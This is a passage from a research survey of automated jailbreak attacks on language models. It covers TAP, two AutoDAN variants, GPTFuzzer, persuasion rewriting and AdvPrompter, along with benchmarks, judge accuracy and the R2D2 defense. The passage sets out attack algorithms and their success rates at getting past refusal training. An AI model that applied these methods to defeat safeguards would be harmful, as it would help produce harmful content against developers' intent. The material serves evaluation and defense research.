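*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues), which first appeared in December 2023, found two weaknesses in PAIR. Many of PAIR's opening prompts followed nearly the same strategy, because every stream starts from the same conversation history. Most of the attacker's prompts were also off topic, so the target could answer them in full without producing anything harmful. After one off-topic prompt, the next was more likely to be off topic too.

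Their method is called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP. It adds a second language model, the evaluator, which checks prompts before the target sees them and also acts as the judge. Each round has four steps:

1. For every prompt kept from the last round, the attacker writes $b$ variations.
2. The evaluator removes the variations that no longer ask for what the original request asked for.
3. The software sends the rest to the target, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
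4. If there is no jailbreak, the software keeps the $w$ prompts with the highest scores and discards the others.

The search stops after $d$ rounds if nothing has worked. With $b = 1$ and no pruning, TAP turns into a single PAIR stream.

Here is one round against the pancake model, with $b = 2$ and $w = 2$. Two prompts are left from the previous round. One sets a scene in which a baker trains an apprentice, and the other asks about breakfast in the 1950s. The replies and scores are invented.

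| New variation | On topic? | Target's reply | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The apprentice's first morning making pancakes | yes | refusal | 1 | no |
| The baker corrects the apprentice's pancake notes | yes | ingredients, but no quantities | 6 | yes |
| What families drank with pancakes in the 1950s | no | never sent | – | no |
| How a 1950s cook made pancakes | yes | vague description | 4 | yes |

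The attacker has written four prompts, and the target has received three of them. The evaluator filtered out the other, a question about drinks that would have produced a helpful reply with no recipe in it. In the next round, the attacker writes two variations of the baker's notes and two of the 1950s cook. Each line of attack keeps its own conversation history, which makes them less likely to all converge on the same idea.

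Mehrotra and colleagues used $b = 4$, $w = 10$ and $d = 10$. The first round can therefore send four prompts, the second 16 and each later round 40, with an overall limit of $w \times b \times d = 400$. The search usually ended long before reaching that limit.

### How much TAP improved on PAIR

For the comparison, both methods used Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator. They were tested on 50 requests that Chao and colleagues had selected from AdvBench. Unlike those in PAIR's own paper, the averages include the requests on which the attack failed.

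| Target | PAIR: success rate | PAIR: average queries | TAP: success rate | TAP: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 37.7 | 76% | 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Gemini-Pro | 81% | 11.3 | 96% | 12.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

*Tree of Attacks* says in its introduction that PAIR averaged 37.7 queries on GPT-4, but its detailed results give that figure for GPT-3.5. Either way, TAP succeeded more often than PAIR on every OpenAI model and used fewer queries.

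TAP's lead over PAIR on Claude 3 Opus is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from making more queries. TAP used twice as many queries as PAIR there on average, and it could make up to 400. PAIR averaged exactly 60 queries on Llama 2, where it never succeeded, which suggests that these runs stopped at 60.

GPT-4's ratings determined both when the search stopped and the reported success rates, so any reply it wrongly rated as a jailbreak counted as a success. Mehrotra and colleagues measured its false positive rate at 13%, so they also labeled the replies by hand, without knowing which method had produced them. By the hand labels, TAP still beat PAIR by 18 percentage points on GPT-4 Turbo, less than half the 40-point gap in the table.

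To separate the effects of branching and pruning, they switched each off with GPT-4 Turbo as the target:

| Version | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |
| Without the off-topic check | 72% | 55.4 |

The version of TAP without branching follows one chain of prompts, so it was run up to 40 times per request to give it a comparable budget. Its success rate was still barely higher than PAIR's 44%. Branching therefore seems to explain most of TAP's improvement over PAIR.

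The off-topic check mainly saves queries, since the average number of queries was about two and a half times as high without it. It may also raise the success rate, because the attack keeps only ten prompts each round, and irrelevant ones with high scores can push out all the relevant ones.

TAP's prompts transferred about as well as PAIR's. Of the 49 that had worked on Vicuna, seven also worked on GPT-4, compared with eight of 47 for PAIR. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, attacking one of the commercial models cost less than $3 per request, which is cheap for a test of 50 requests but far more than the three cents PAIR cost with an open attacker and an open target.

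### AutoDAN: breeding hand-written jailbreaks

PAIR and TAP use only the target's text, whereas *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses its probabilities. Like GCG, AutoDAN looks for a prompt that makes the target likely to begin its response by agreeing. It needs no gradients, however, because it searches with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate prompts, recombines the best ones and makes occasional random changes.

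The starting point is a hand-written jailbreak in the style of DAN. GPT-4 rewrites it many times to create the first population. Each prompt $J_i$ then gets a fitness score $S_i$, which is the logarithm of the probability that the target will begin its reply with the desired opening. The algorithm improves the population at two levels:

- **Words.** Each word gets the average score of the prompts that contain it, combined with its score from the previous round. High-scoring words then replace near-synonyms in other prompts.
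- **Sentences.** The best 10% of prompts go into the next round unchanged. The algorithm selects parents for the rest, and pairs of parents may swap sentences. With a probability of 1%, GPT-4 also rewrites a prompt.

The chance of selecting a prompt as a parent is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the prompts in the selection. Since $S_i$ is the logarithm of a probability, $e^{S_i}$ is that probability itself. A prompt that gives the desired opening a 20% chance is therefore four times as likely to become a parent as one that gives it 5%.

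In tests on 520 AdvBench requests, the hand-written prompt alone succeeded 2% of the time against Llama 2. AutoDAN raised this to 61%, compared with 45% for GCG. Any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success. When GPT-4 judged the replies instead, AutoDAN still led GCG, 66% to 43%. On Vicuna, both methods exceeded 97% by the refusal-phrase measure.

The larger difference between AutoDAN and GCG was in readability. On Llama 2, AutoDAN's prompts had an average perplexity of 54, compared with 1,028 for GCG's. A perplexity filter did not affect AutoDAN's success rate.

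Liu and colleagues measured how much the language model and other components contributed by adding them one at a time to a simple version of the algorithm. Starting from the DAN prompt raised the success rate on Llama 2 from 27% to 42%. Having GPT-4 make the changes, instead of swapping in synonyms, raised it to 56%, and the word-level search added another five points.

AutoDAN was only slightly faster than GCG, taking about 12 minutes per request against 15 on the same hardware. Chao and colleagues had measured 1.8 hours for GCG. Much of the difference is probably because Liu and colleagues stopped GCG as soon as the refusal phrases disappeared.

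AutoDAN also needs the model's probabilities, so it is limited to models whose internals the attacker can read, unless the prompts transfer. Prompts developed on Llama 2 worked on 66% of requests to GPT-3.5 but fewer than 1% of requests to GPT-4. Liu and colleagues also report that the search does badly when Llama 2 has a strong system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the user's text). Their main tests on Llama 2 left out the system prompt.

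### The other AutoDAN

A second method with the same name appeared that month. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, started from GCG's gradient search and tried to make the suffix readable. Their algorithm writes the suffix from left to right, one token at a time, as a language model writes ordinary text. It first shortlists tokens that look promising for both the attack and readability, and then scores each candidate $x$ by

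$$w \log p(\text{desired opening} \mid \text{prompt so far}, x) + \log p(x \mid \text{prompt so far})$$

where $w$ sets the weight of the attack. It then draws the next token at random, with a preference for high scores.

Which term of the sum has more influence depends on the preceding text. Many words would sound natural after "a stack of", so the first term can shift the choice toward one that helps the attack. If the text is "a stack of panca", almost nothing but "kes" makes sense, and the choice depends mainly on the second term. GCG with a penalty for high perplexity had failed to produce suffixes that were both fluent and effective, probably because changing an early word can spoil everything after it.

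This AutoDAN needs white-box access but no hand-written jailbreak to start from, though its suffixes often used the same strategies as hand-written jailbreaks. The suffixes it found using a single open model also transferred to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 better than GCG's did. The two AutoDAN methods are easy to confuse in tables of results, but according to Liu and colleagues, two open-source benchmarks from 2024 included the one that uses a genetic algorithm.

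### GPTFuzzer: varying a pool of templates

Software testers have long used fuzzing, which means feeding a program many slightly altered inputs to find bugs. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied this to jailbreak templates, which are prompts with a blank for the harmful question. It started with a collection of 77 templates written by people. In each round, the software picks a template and ChatGPT changes it in one of five ways: writing something new in the same style, merging it with another template, adding to it, shortening it or rephrasing it. If the new version works, the software adds it to the collection.

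The selection rule favors templates with a good record but sometimes picks others, because always picking the best one would soon fill the pool with near-copies. In a test on Llama 2, this rule produced a template that worked on 60 of 100 questions, compared with 37 for random selection.

The best hand-written template got ChatGPT to answer 99 of the 100 questions, but Llama 2 only 20. For 46 questions, none of the 77 templates got Llama 2 to answer. Starting from the five best templates, GPTFuzzer got answers to all 46, with an average of 22 queries per question. Starting from templates that had never worked on Llama 2, it still got answers to 21 of them, but averaged 359 queries.

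Templates that GPTFuzzer developed on three other models also transferred to Claude 2. With five attempts per question, they succeeded on more than 90% of questions, while PAIR had a 0% success rate on a later version of Claude 2. The studies used different questions and judges, so this doesn't prove that templates were the better attack, but PAIR's result is no evidence that Claude 2 was immune.

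Yu and colleagues acknowledge that new templates tend to resemble the old ones and that the search can take many queries. The harmful question also stays in the prompt word for word, so a simple keyword filter could find it.

### Persuasion

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) took their strategies from social science instead of earlier jailbreaks. They listed 40 persuasion techniques, from citing evidence to false promises, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite a request using any one of them. For example, an emotional appeal to the pancake model might mention a grandmother's lost recipe. In a first test on GPT-3.5, logical appeals and endorsements by authorities were among the most effective techniques, and threats were among the less effective.

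The persuasion attack tries 40 techniques one at a time, each in a new session, until one works, and it does not adapt to refusals. One pass through all 40 is called a "trial". With three trials, or up to 120 prompts per request, the attack succeeded on 88% of 50 requests to GPT-4 and 68% to Llama 2. PAIR, with 40 streams of three turns, succeeded on 54% for GPT-4 and 30% for Llama 2. With ten trials, or up to 400 prompts per request, the persuasion attack reached at least 92% on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With three trials, it never succeeded on either Claude model.

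Zeng and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to persuade, because attacks succeeded sooner on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5. After three trials, though, the success rates were 88% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-3.5, a difference of one request out of 50.

Perplexity filters didn't work against such fluent text, so the researchers tried other defenses. The most effective one for GPT-4, having another model paraphrase each prompt first, lowered the attack success rate only from 92% to 60%. *Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the same 40 persuasion techniques and fine-tunes an attacker model on requests rewritten with the five most effective ones. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) skips the fine-tuning and uses a model without refusal training to rewrite the requests.

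### Why PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN became baselines

The table compares the methods by what an attacker would need. In it, AutoDAN means the genetic algorithm.

| Method | Access to the target | Prompts | Effort per request | Human-written material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | weights and gradients | gibberish suffix | about 256,000 evaluations | none |
| AutoDAN | output probabilities | readable | up to 100 rounds, about 12 minutes | a jailbreak to start from |
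| GPTFuzzer | text only | readable | 22 to 359 queries on hard questions to Llama 2 | 77 templates |
| PAIR | text only | readable | at most 90 queries | instructions with examples |
| TAP | text only | readable | at most 400 queries, often under 30 | instructions with examples |
| Persuasion | text only | readable | at most 40 queries per trial | list of techniques, training examples |

All the methods that produce readable prompts from text access alone use some human input. The instructions in PAIR and TAP include examples of what to write, although neither method starts from a known jailbreak. PAIR did noticeably worse without these examples.

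Researchers gave practical reasons for their choice of baselines. Liu and colleagues picked GCG because it was a pioneering method with public code, and Mehrotra and colleagues picked PAIR and GCG because both had public code and led their categories. Similar considerations probably made PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN standard choices. PAIR and TAP cost little to run against any new chatbot, and PAIR is the natural comparison for TAP. AutoDAN suits an attacker who has the model's weights but wants a readable prompt, a case that PAIR and TAP leave out. By contrast, GPTFuzzer requires a stock of templates that may go out of date, and the persuasion attack requires a fine-tuned model.

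Reported success rates for PAIR and GCG varied widely between papers, which made them less useful as shared baselines. For PAIR on Llama 2, Mehrotra and colleagues measured 0%, Chao and colleagues 4% and Zeng and colleagues 30%. For GCG on the same version of Llama 2, the papers on PAIR, persuasion, AutoDAN and TAP list 2%, 16%, 45% and 54%, respectively. The papers used different requests, judges and settings, so a new attack could look strong or weak depending on which of these figures it was compared with.

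## 2024: shared benchmarks, standard baselines and better judges

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different evaluation setups in ten earlier papers on automated attacks, and designed a shared test, HarmBench, to replace them. For example, Zou and colleagues had searched responses to AdvBench requests for refusal phrases, while Yu and colleagues had used a fine-tuned classifier to judge responses to a different set of 100 questions. Mehrotra and colleagues had reused PAIR's 50 requests and GPT-4 judge, but such reuse was unusual.

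Response length caused a less obvious problem. When a judge checked for refusal phrases, changing the number of tokens the target generated could change an attack's success rate by up to 30%. Suppose our pancake model starts with a paragraph on the history of pancakes and then apologizes that it can't share a recipe. A researcher who cuts off the response after 50 tokens misses the apology and counts a success, while one who cuts it off after 200 tokens counts a refusal.

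### What HarmBench contains

HarmBench has 510 harmful tasks, called behaviors. Of these, 200 are short requests like those in AdvBench, 100 come with background text that the request refers to, 100 ask for copyrighted text such as song lyrics, and 110 include an image. Mazeika and colleagues found only 58 distinct behaviors among the roughly 500 in AdvBench, because many were near-duplicates.

One of the researchers also searched Google for the same information and found it for half of a sample of 20 AdvBench behaviors, but for none of 20 behaviors with background text. A jailbreak that works on the second group therefore gives an attacker more than a search engine would.

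HarmBench reserves 410 behaviors for final tests and leaves 100 for developing attacks. It also has a development classifier to guide an attack's search and a separate classifier to give the final score. PAIR and TAP had used one judge for both, so its mistakes could count as successes. On human-labeled responses, the development classifier made 51 mistakes and the final one made 41, with 26 in common. Using separate classifiers should therefore remove some but not all of these false successes.

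To train the final classifier, Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 label thousands of responses, collected those that a version of Llama 2 labeled differently, and fine-tuned Llama 2 on them, repeating the process 15 times. The classifier counts a response as a success if it is a clear attempt at what was asked, even a poor one. A pancake recipe with far too much salt would count, but a vague one wouldn't. This keeps a target's limited ability from being mistaken for good safeguards. For copyrighted text, a separate program checks whether the response reproduces the original.

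Every target writes up to 512 tokens and always picks the most probable one, so length and chance no longer affect the comparison.

### No attack worked everywhere

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 attacks on 33 models and defenses. The table gives success rates in percent on the 200 short requests. The plain-request column is a control with no attack. GCG and AutoDAN can't run directly on closed models, so the GCG figures marked "t" are for suffixes transferred from Llama 2 and Vicuna.

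| Target | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 34.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | 13.5 | 87.0 | 59.0 | 71.4 | 82.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0 | 88.0 | 61.0 | 78.0 | 93.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0 | 90.5 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | 35.0 | 55.8 t | 41.0 | 46.7 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.0 | 21.0 t | 39.0 | 41.7 | – |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.2 t | 2.0 | 2.0 | – |

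AutoDAN was the best of these attacks on Mistral and Zephyr but almost never worked on Llama 2, where GCG did best. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that no attack or defense is uniformly effective. The evidence on defenses comes mainly from open models, since no attack in the table succeeded more than 2% of the time on Claude 2. Anthropic's service also filtered requests, and the researchers couldn't switch the filter off, so the low success rate doesn't show how well the model itself resists attacks.

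Some of the scores are less impressive when compared with the control column, which shows the results for plain requests. Zephyr's developers had not trained it to refuse, and it answered 83% of plain requests. PAIR scored lower on Zephyr, probably because some of its rewritten prompts no longer asked for the original content. On this version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, PAIR scored 41%, only six points above plain requests.

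To save money, Mazeika and colleagues also weakened PAIR and TAP by using Mixtral in place of the closed models these attacks normally use. In a separate run, they used GPT-4 as both target and evaluator for TAP, then tried the resulting prompts on other models. These prompts worked on 82% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, about twice TAP's score in the table. A new attack that beats HarmBench's version of TAP may therefore not beat TAP with a strong evaluator.

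Within six model families, with sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, larger models were not harder to attack than smaller ones. Differences between families were much larger, which suggests that training matters more than size. Anthropic had found in 2022 that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. Even without an attack, requests with background text succeeded 46% of the time on average, compared with 24% for short requests.

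### R2D2: training against a moving attack

Mazeika and colleagues also used GCG to train a model to refuse. GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one prompt, which is far too slow if every training step needs new ones. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), keeps a pool of 180 prompts and improves a few of them at a time. Each training step works like this:

1. The software draws eight prompts from the pool and runs five steps of GCG on each, against the model as it currently stands.
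2. It calculates two losses for these prompts, one that penalizes the opening GCG wants and one that rewards a refusal.
3. It adds an ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, to keep the model useful, and updates the weights.

After every 50 updates, the software restarts a fifth of the pool from scratch to keep the prompts varied. The two losses on the attack prompts are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\left(1 - p(t \mid x)\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log p(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x)$$

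where $x$ is the prompt, $t$ is the opening GCG wants and $t_{\text{refusal}}$ is a fixed refusal. If a prompt gives "Sure, here is a pancake recipe" a probability of 50%, the away loss is 0.69. If training lowers the probability to 5%, the loss falls to 0.05. Meanwhile, raising the probability of the refusal from 10% to 90% cuts the toward loss from 2.3 to 0.1.

The training took 16 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. Zephyr is the natural comparison because it started from the same base model. On the short requests, GCG's success rate fell from 90.5% on Zephyr to zero on the R2D2 model, and AutoDAN's fell from 97.5% to 10.5%. PAIR's fell only from 70% to 57.5%, and TAP's from 83% to 76.5%. The R2D2 model refused 99% of plain requests, so it had learned to refuse harmful requests that were stated openly, but often not those that a language model had rewritten. Mazeika and colleagues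 suggest that adversarial training may need several different kinds of attack.

R2D2 scored 6.0 on a test of general conversational ability, while a standard chat version of the same base model scored 6.5, so the protection may have reduced its quality somewhat.

### JailbreakBench and its stored prompts

HarmBench runs every attack with fixed code, but *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) lets the attack code vary because a good attacker adapts to the defense. It standardizes the test's inputs and outputs instead. Many earlier papers had withheld their prompts, and websites that collected jailbreak prompts had gone offline. JailbreakBench stores each submitted prompt with the response, verdict, number of queries and settings, so other researchers can check a result without rerunning the attack.

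Its dataset has 100 harmful behaviors in ten categories, about half of them new. Each comes with a harmless request on the same topic, to identify models and defenses that refuse too much. For the pancake model, the harmless request paired with "give me a pancake recipe" might be "describe a famous pancake restaurant". Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests and Vicuna refused 9%, so some of Llama 2's resistance to attack probably comes from a tendency to refuse requests in general.

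The threat model (the rules on access) requires each entry to be labeled black-box, white-box or transfer. Attackers may not change the target's system prompt or write the start of its response. Targets run at temperature zero and generate 150 tokens by default, compared with 512 in HarmBench. The judge is Llama 3 70B with a special prompt, and attacks may not use it during their search.

These are the first results, in percent:

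| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69 | 0 | 71 | 34 |
| GCG | 80 | 3 | 47 | 4 |
| AIM, a hand-written template | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Template with random search | 89 | 90 | 93 | 78 |

AIM had worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 in the tests by Wei and colleagues, but OpenAI had probably blocked it since. The random search attack starts from a hand-tuned template and a suffix prepared in advance, then makes random changes to the suffix and keeps those that make the desired opening of the target's response more likely. It needs the target's output probabilities but no gradients. Random search succeeded 90% of the time against Llama 2, which would have seemed nearly immune if tested with only PAIR, GCG and AIM.

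Shared benchmarks did not replace the older tests. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) calls a 50-request subset of AdvBench the most common benchmark in earlier black-box work, and uses HarmBench as a second test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) points out that several newer benchmarks, including JailbreakBench, define their own categories of harm, so results for a category on one benchmark don't carry over to another.

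### StrongREJECT and empty jailbreaks

HarmBench asks whether the target tried to comply. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, asked whether the response would help the attacker. They had tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and reportedly worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. GPT-4 did respond, but the instructions they got back were so vague that nobody could have followed them. They call such a result an empty jailbreak. The pancake version would be:

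> Of course! Here is a pancake recipe. Gather the ingredients, combine them in the right amounts and cook the mixture until it is done.

Some existing datasets made this harder to notice because their questions had no clear answer. StrongREJECT has 313 requests that major models refuse but that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so a judge can tell a good response from a bad one. A language model grades each response by the formula

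$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates the response from 1 to 5 on how specific it is and on how convincing it is, and the software converts both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a response lists flour, milk and eggs but no quantities, and gets 3 for being specific and 4 for being convincing. These become 0.5 and 0.75, and the score is 0.625. The empty recipe above would get zero, because a response with no useful details counts as a refusal under the grading instructions.

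An average StrongREJECT score of 0.5 could mean that half the responses were perfect and half were refusals, or that every response was mediocre, so the average is not a success rate.

Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreak methods on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Most scored far lower than their original papers suggest. PAIR and the persuasion attack by Zeng and colleagues were among the most effective, so attacks written by language models did comparatively well under a stricter measure. An attacker who could choose the best method for each request would have averaged a score of at least 0.95 on each model.

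They suspected that many jailbreaks make the target's answers worse. To test this, they ran the same methods on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its refusal training. Dolphin answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, so any change in its score under one must come from the quality of its answers. The methods that most often got the other models to comply tended to lower both Dolphin's scores and GPT-4o's scores on 171 harmless exam questions.

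However, Souly and colleagues counted any response without a refusal phrase as compliance, even if it was confused or garbled. Methods that confuse models would therefore seem to increase compliance as well as harm performance, which may exaggerate the link between the two.

### Four kinds of judge

*JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 90 papers and sorted their judges into four types. Human judges are the usual reference standard, but they are slow and expensive; one study paid them $27.50 an hour. Searching for refusal phrases costs almost nothing and was still the second most common method, at 23% of uses. Trained classifiers are cheap to run, but their verdicts depend on their training data. Prompted chat models, such as GPT-4 with grading instructions, were the most common type. Their verdicts depend on the wording of the instructions, and the company that provides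 the model can change it without notice.

The types of automatic judge would reach different verdicts on the empty pancake recipe. These verdicts follow from each judge's published rules, not from a test.

| Judge | What it looks for | Likely verdict on the empty recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | any phrase from a fixed list | success, since it contains none |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | a clear attempt at the task | failure, since it is too vague |
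| PAIR's prompted GPT-4 judge | a score from 1 to 10, where only 10 counts | perhaps 3, so a failure |
| StrongREJECT's prompted judge | useful details | 0 out of 1 |

Phrase matching can also mistake a compliant answer for a refusal. The GCG paper's list of refusal phrases includes the word "creativity", so a complete and accurate recipe that encouraged creativity with the toppings would count as a refusal.

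In the PAIR paper, Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 100 pairs of prompts and responses, about half of them jailbreaks. Three experts labeled each pair and agreed about 95% of the time. Their majority vote counted as the correct answer. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues later ran a similar test with 200 jailbreak attempts and 100 harmless examples. The table lists each judge's agreement with the human majority, false positives (responses wrongly counted as jailbreaks) and false negatives (jailbreaks missed), in that order.

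| Judge | PAIR's test, 100 pairs | JailbreakBench's test, 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 80%, 23%, 16% | 56%, 64%, 9% |
| GPT-4 | 88%, 16%, 7% | 90%, 10%, 9% |
| Llama Guard | 76%, 7%, 47% | 72%, 9%, 61% |
| HarmBench classifier | – | 78%, 27%, 13% |
| Llama 3 70B | – | 91%, 12%, 6% |

Phrase matching did much worse in the later test, probably because of the harmless examples. An answer to a harmless question contains no refusal, so phrase matching counts it as a jailbreak.

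Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard as the judge for PAIR over GPT-4, which agreed with people more often but was a closed model and had more than twice as many false positives. Llama Guard, however, missed almost half of the real jailbreaks.

These error rates can change a reported success rate a great deal. If an attack really succeeds on a share $r$ of requests, the expected result is

$$\text{reported ASR} = r\,(1 - \text{FNR}) + (1 - r)\,\text{FPR}$$

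where FNR and FPR are the judge's false negative and false positive rates. Applying the rates from PAIR's test gives:

| True success rate | Refusal phrases | GPT-4 | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 16% | 7% |
| 20% | 35% | 31% | 16% |
| 80% | 72% | 78% | 44% |

An attack that never works could therefore appear to succeed on almost a quarter of requests, and one that usually works could appear to fail more than half the time. Real error rates also vary with the attack, so researchers can't correct published results with the formula alone.

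The choice of judge may change which attack wins. On Vicuna, PAIR beat GCG by 88% to 56% when Llama Guard was the judge. In JailbreakBench, which uses the same 100 behaviors, GCG won by 80% to 69% with Llama 3 70B as the judge. PAIR had an advantage in the first comparison because it also used Llama Guard to decide when to stop searching. The runs may have differed in other ways too.

Souly and colleagues directly tested how well automatic judges rank jailbreak methods. They paid five people to rate 1,361 responses, most of them from jailbreak attempts, and compared these ratings with those of several automatic judges. The first column below shows how far each judge's average rating was above or below the human average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second shows how well the judge's ranking of jailbreak methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 a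 complete reversal.

| Judge | Average difference from people | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| PAIR's grading prompt | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, prompted judge | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, trained classifier | −0.02 | 0.90 |

Phrase matching tended to rank worse methods above better ones. The moderation filter screens for offensive language and misses harmful instructions written in neutral prose.

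HarmBench's classifier did well here but agreed with people on only 78% of the JailbreakBench examples, where it raised many false alarms on harmless requests. It agreed with people on 93% of the examples in HarmBench's own test, but the researchers had used the same labeled responses to tune the GPT-4 instructions from which the classifier learned. A judge's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the test set, and the figure its developers report is likely to be too high. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) later found that the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges still performed well.

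### Queries, computing time, perplexity, transfer and diversity

Researchers usually report other measures alongside the attack success rate, but not always the same ones. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* argues that this inconsistency makes attacks difficult to compare.

The average number of queries can leave out failed requests, as in PAIR's paper. JailbreakBench reports an average of 88 queries for PAIR on Llama 2, where PAIR never succeeded, so that average must include failures. Query counts can also leave out work done in advance. The random search attack needed only 25 queries per request on Llama 2, not counting those used to tune its template and prepare its starting suffix. JailbreakBench also counts tokens, because some queries are much longer than others.

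Computing time includes work done outside the target model, such as running the attacker model, but it depends on the hardware. The N-gram paper instead counts floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps, so results from different machines can be compared. Outsiders can't calculate this number for a closed model without knowing its size, and it leaves out human labor, such as the hours spent writing a template.

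Each language model gives its own perplexity for the same text. The N-gram paper replaces the language model with a table of how often pairs of adjacent tokens occur in a trillion tokens of text. Leaving aside a small correction for pairs that never occur, the probability of token $w_n$ after $w_{n-1}$ is

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

where $C$ is a count. If "maple" occurs 1,000 times and "syrup" follows it 400 times, the probability is 0.4. The filter computes perplexity in windows of eight tokens, with a threshold set to let 99.9% of ordinary text through.

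The researchers adapted each attack to use only prompts that pass this filter, then tested the attacks on ten open models. GCG's average success rate fell from 28% to 24%, AutoDAN's from 22% to 19% and random search's from 89% to 82%. PAIR stayed at 13%. Attacks that produce gibberish by default still beat PAIR when their prompts had to look more natural, although they had access to the models' probabilities or gradients and PAIR did not. Low perplexity also doesn't make a prompt hard to detect, because a simple keyword filter can catch a fluent request.

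A transfer rate means little without the names of both the model used to develop the prompts and the model they were tested on. HarmBench's researchers developed TAP prompts on GPT-4 that worked for 80% of the short requests on an earlier version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but for none on Claude 2. The rate also depends on which prompts a paper counts. In PAIR's transfer test, Chao and colleagues included only prompts that had already worked on the original model, which gives a higher percentage than counting every request.

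Diversity measures how much an attack's prompts differ from one another, for example in their wording or in the distance between their embeddings. The attack success rate doesn't measure this, so one template that works on 80 requests scores the same as 80 different ideas that each work on one. The difference matters to developers because blocking the template would stop all 80 attacks, as happened with AIM on GPT-4. Diversity is useful only when measured on prompts that work, since random text is also diverse. Prompts can also score as diverse while sharing a strategy. For example, 80 differently worded stories about a baker may all exploit the same weakness.

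## 2024 to 2026: models trained to write jailbreak prompts

PAIR and TAP start from scratch for every request, and so does GCG when it searches for one suffix per request. From 2024, researchers also trained models to write jailbreak prompts. Training takes a lot of compute but happens only once, and the attacker model can then write a prompt for a new request in a second or two.

In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker against a 7-billion-parameter target in about 16 hours on two A100 graphics processors. The older methods they compared it with took at least 20 minutes per prompt, so on equal hardware the training saves time after about 50 prompts. But an ordinary language model can write a hundred prompts in seconds without any attack training, and some may work. Training is therefore worthwhile only if it gives better results than using the same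 computation to generate more attempts with an ordinary model.

### How AdvPrompter learns

The attacker is the base version of Llama 2, which continues text and has had no chat or refusal training. It reads a harmful request and writes a suffix of up to 30 tokens for it. For a request $x$, a suffix $q$ and a desired opening $y$, Paulus and colleagues look for the suffix that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(x, q, y) = \ell_\phi(y \mid x, q) + \lambda\, \ell_\eta(q \mid x)$$

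The first term is GCG's loss, except that the $t$-th token of the opening has weight $1/t$, so the first token counts most. The second term, the fluency penalty, is the sum of the negative log-probabilities that the base model assigns to the suffix's tokens, weighted by $\lambda$.

We can compare two suffixes for our pancake model, using invented numbers and $\lambda = 0.1$. A string of gibberish makes the desired opening very likely, so its first loss is only 0.5, but its fluency loss is 200, which gives a total of $0.5 + 0.1 \times 200 = 20.5$. A phrase that places the recipe in a cooking class has losses of 2 and 50, which give a total of $2 + 0.1 \times 50 = 7$. The phrase is the better suffix because its total loss is lower.

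Nobody can calculate the best suffix directly, so the training alternates between two steps:

1. **Search.** For each training request, the attacker model proposes 48 candidates for the next token of the suffix. The software tests them on the target and favors those with the lowest loss. It repeats this until the suffix is complete, working on four partial suffixes at a time.
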